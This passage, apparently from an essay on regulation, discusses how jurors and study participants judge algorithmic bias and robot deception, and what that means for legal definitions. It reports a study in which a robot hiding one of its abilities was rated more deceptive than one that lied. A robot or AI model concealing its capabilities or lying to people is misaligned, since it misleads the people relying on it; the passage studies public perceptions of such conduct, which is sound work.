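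Jurors' judgments depend heavily on the legal test they are given. The 225 men who rated the company's liability had read that the claim required intentional prejudice, so their lower ratings for the algorithm may be a sensible application of that test rather than a bias in favour of machines. Their beliefs about the algorithm's motives would be irrelevant to a claim about disparate impact, and a judge could tell jurors so. As American agencies move towards intent tests, jurors' assumptions about an algorithm's motives could affect more cases.

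Regulators also need to know how people use words like "deceptive" if they want the public to understand a warning. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a 2024 study in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of deception by robots. Participants considered a robot that hid one of its abilities more deceptive than one that lied, and approved of it less. The study used only one story for each kind, so the details of the stories may explain the difference. But if people do object to concealment more than to lies, a company that promises only that its robot will never say anything false has not addressed their greater concern.

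These findings don't settle which definition a regulator should adopt. People may say a robot lied, as 92% did, even if robots have no intentions, and they may be less outraged at an algorithm even if the women it rejected lost just as much. A regulator also has purposes that ordinary speakers don't. Most of Kneer's participants called Ken's statement a lie even when it was true, which is reasonable if they were judging his honesty. But a consumer agency trying to keep people from being misled has little reason to pursue Ken for correctly telling a guest that the manager was out.
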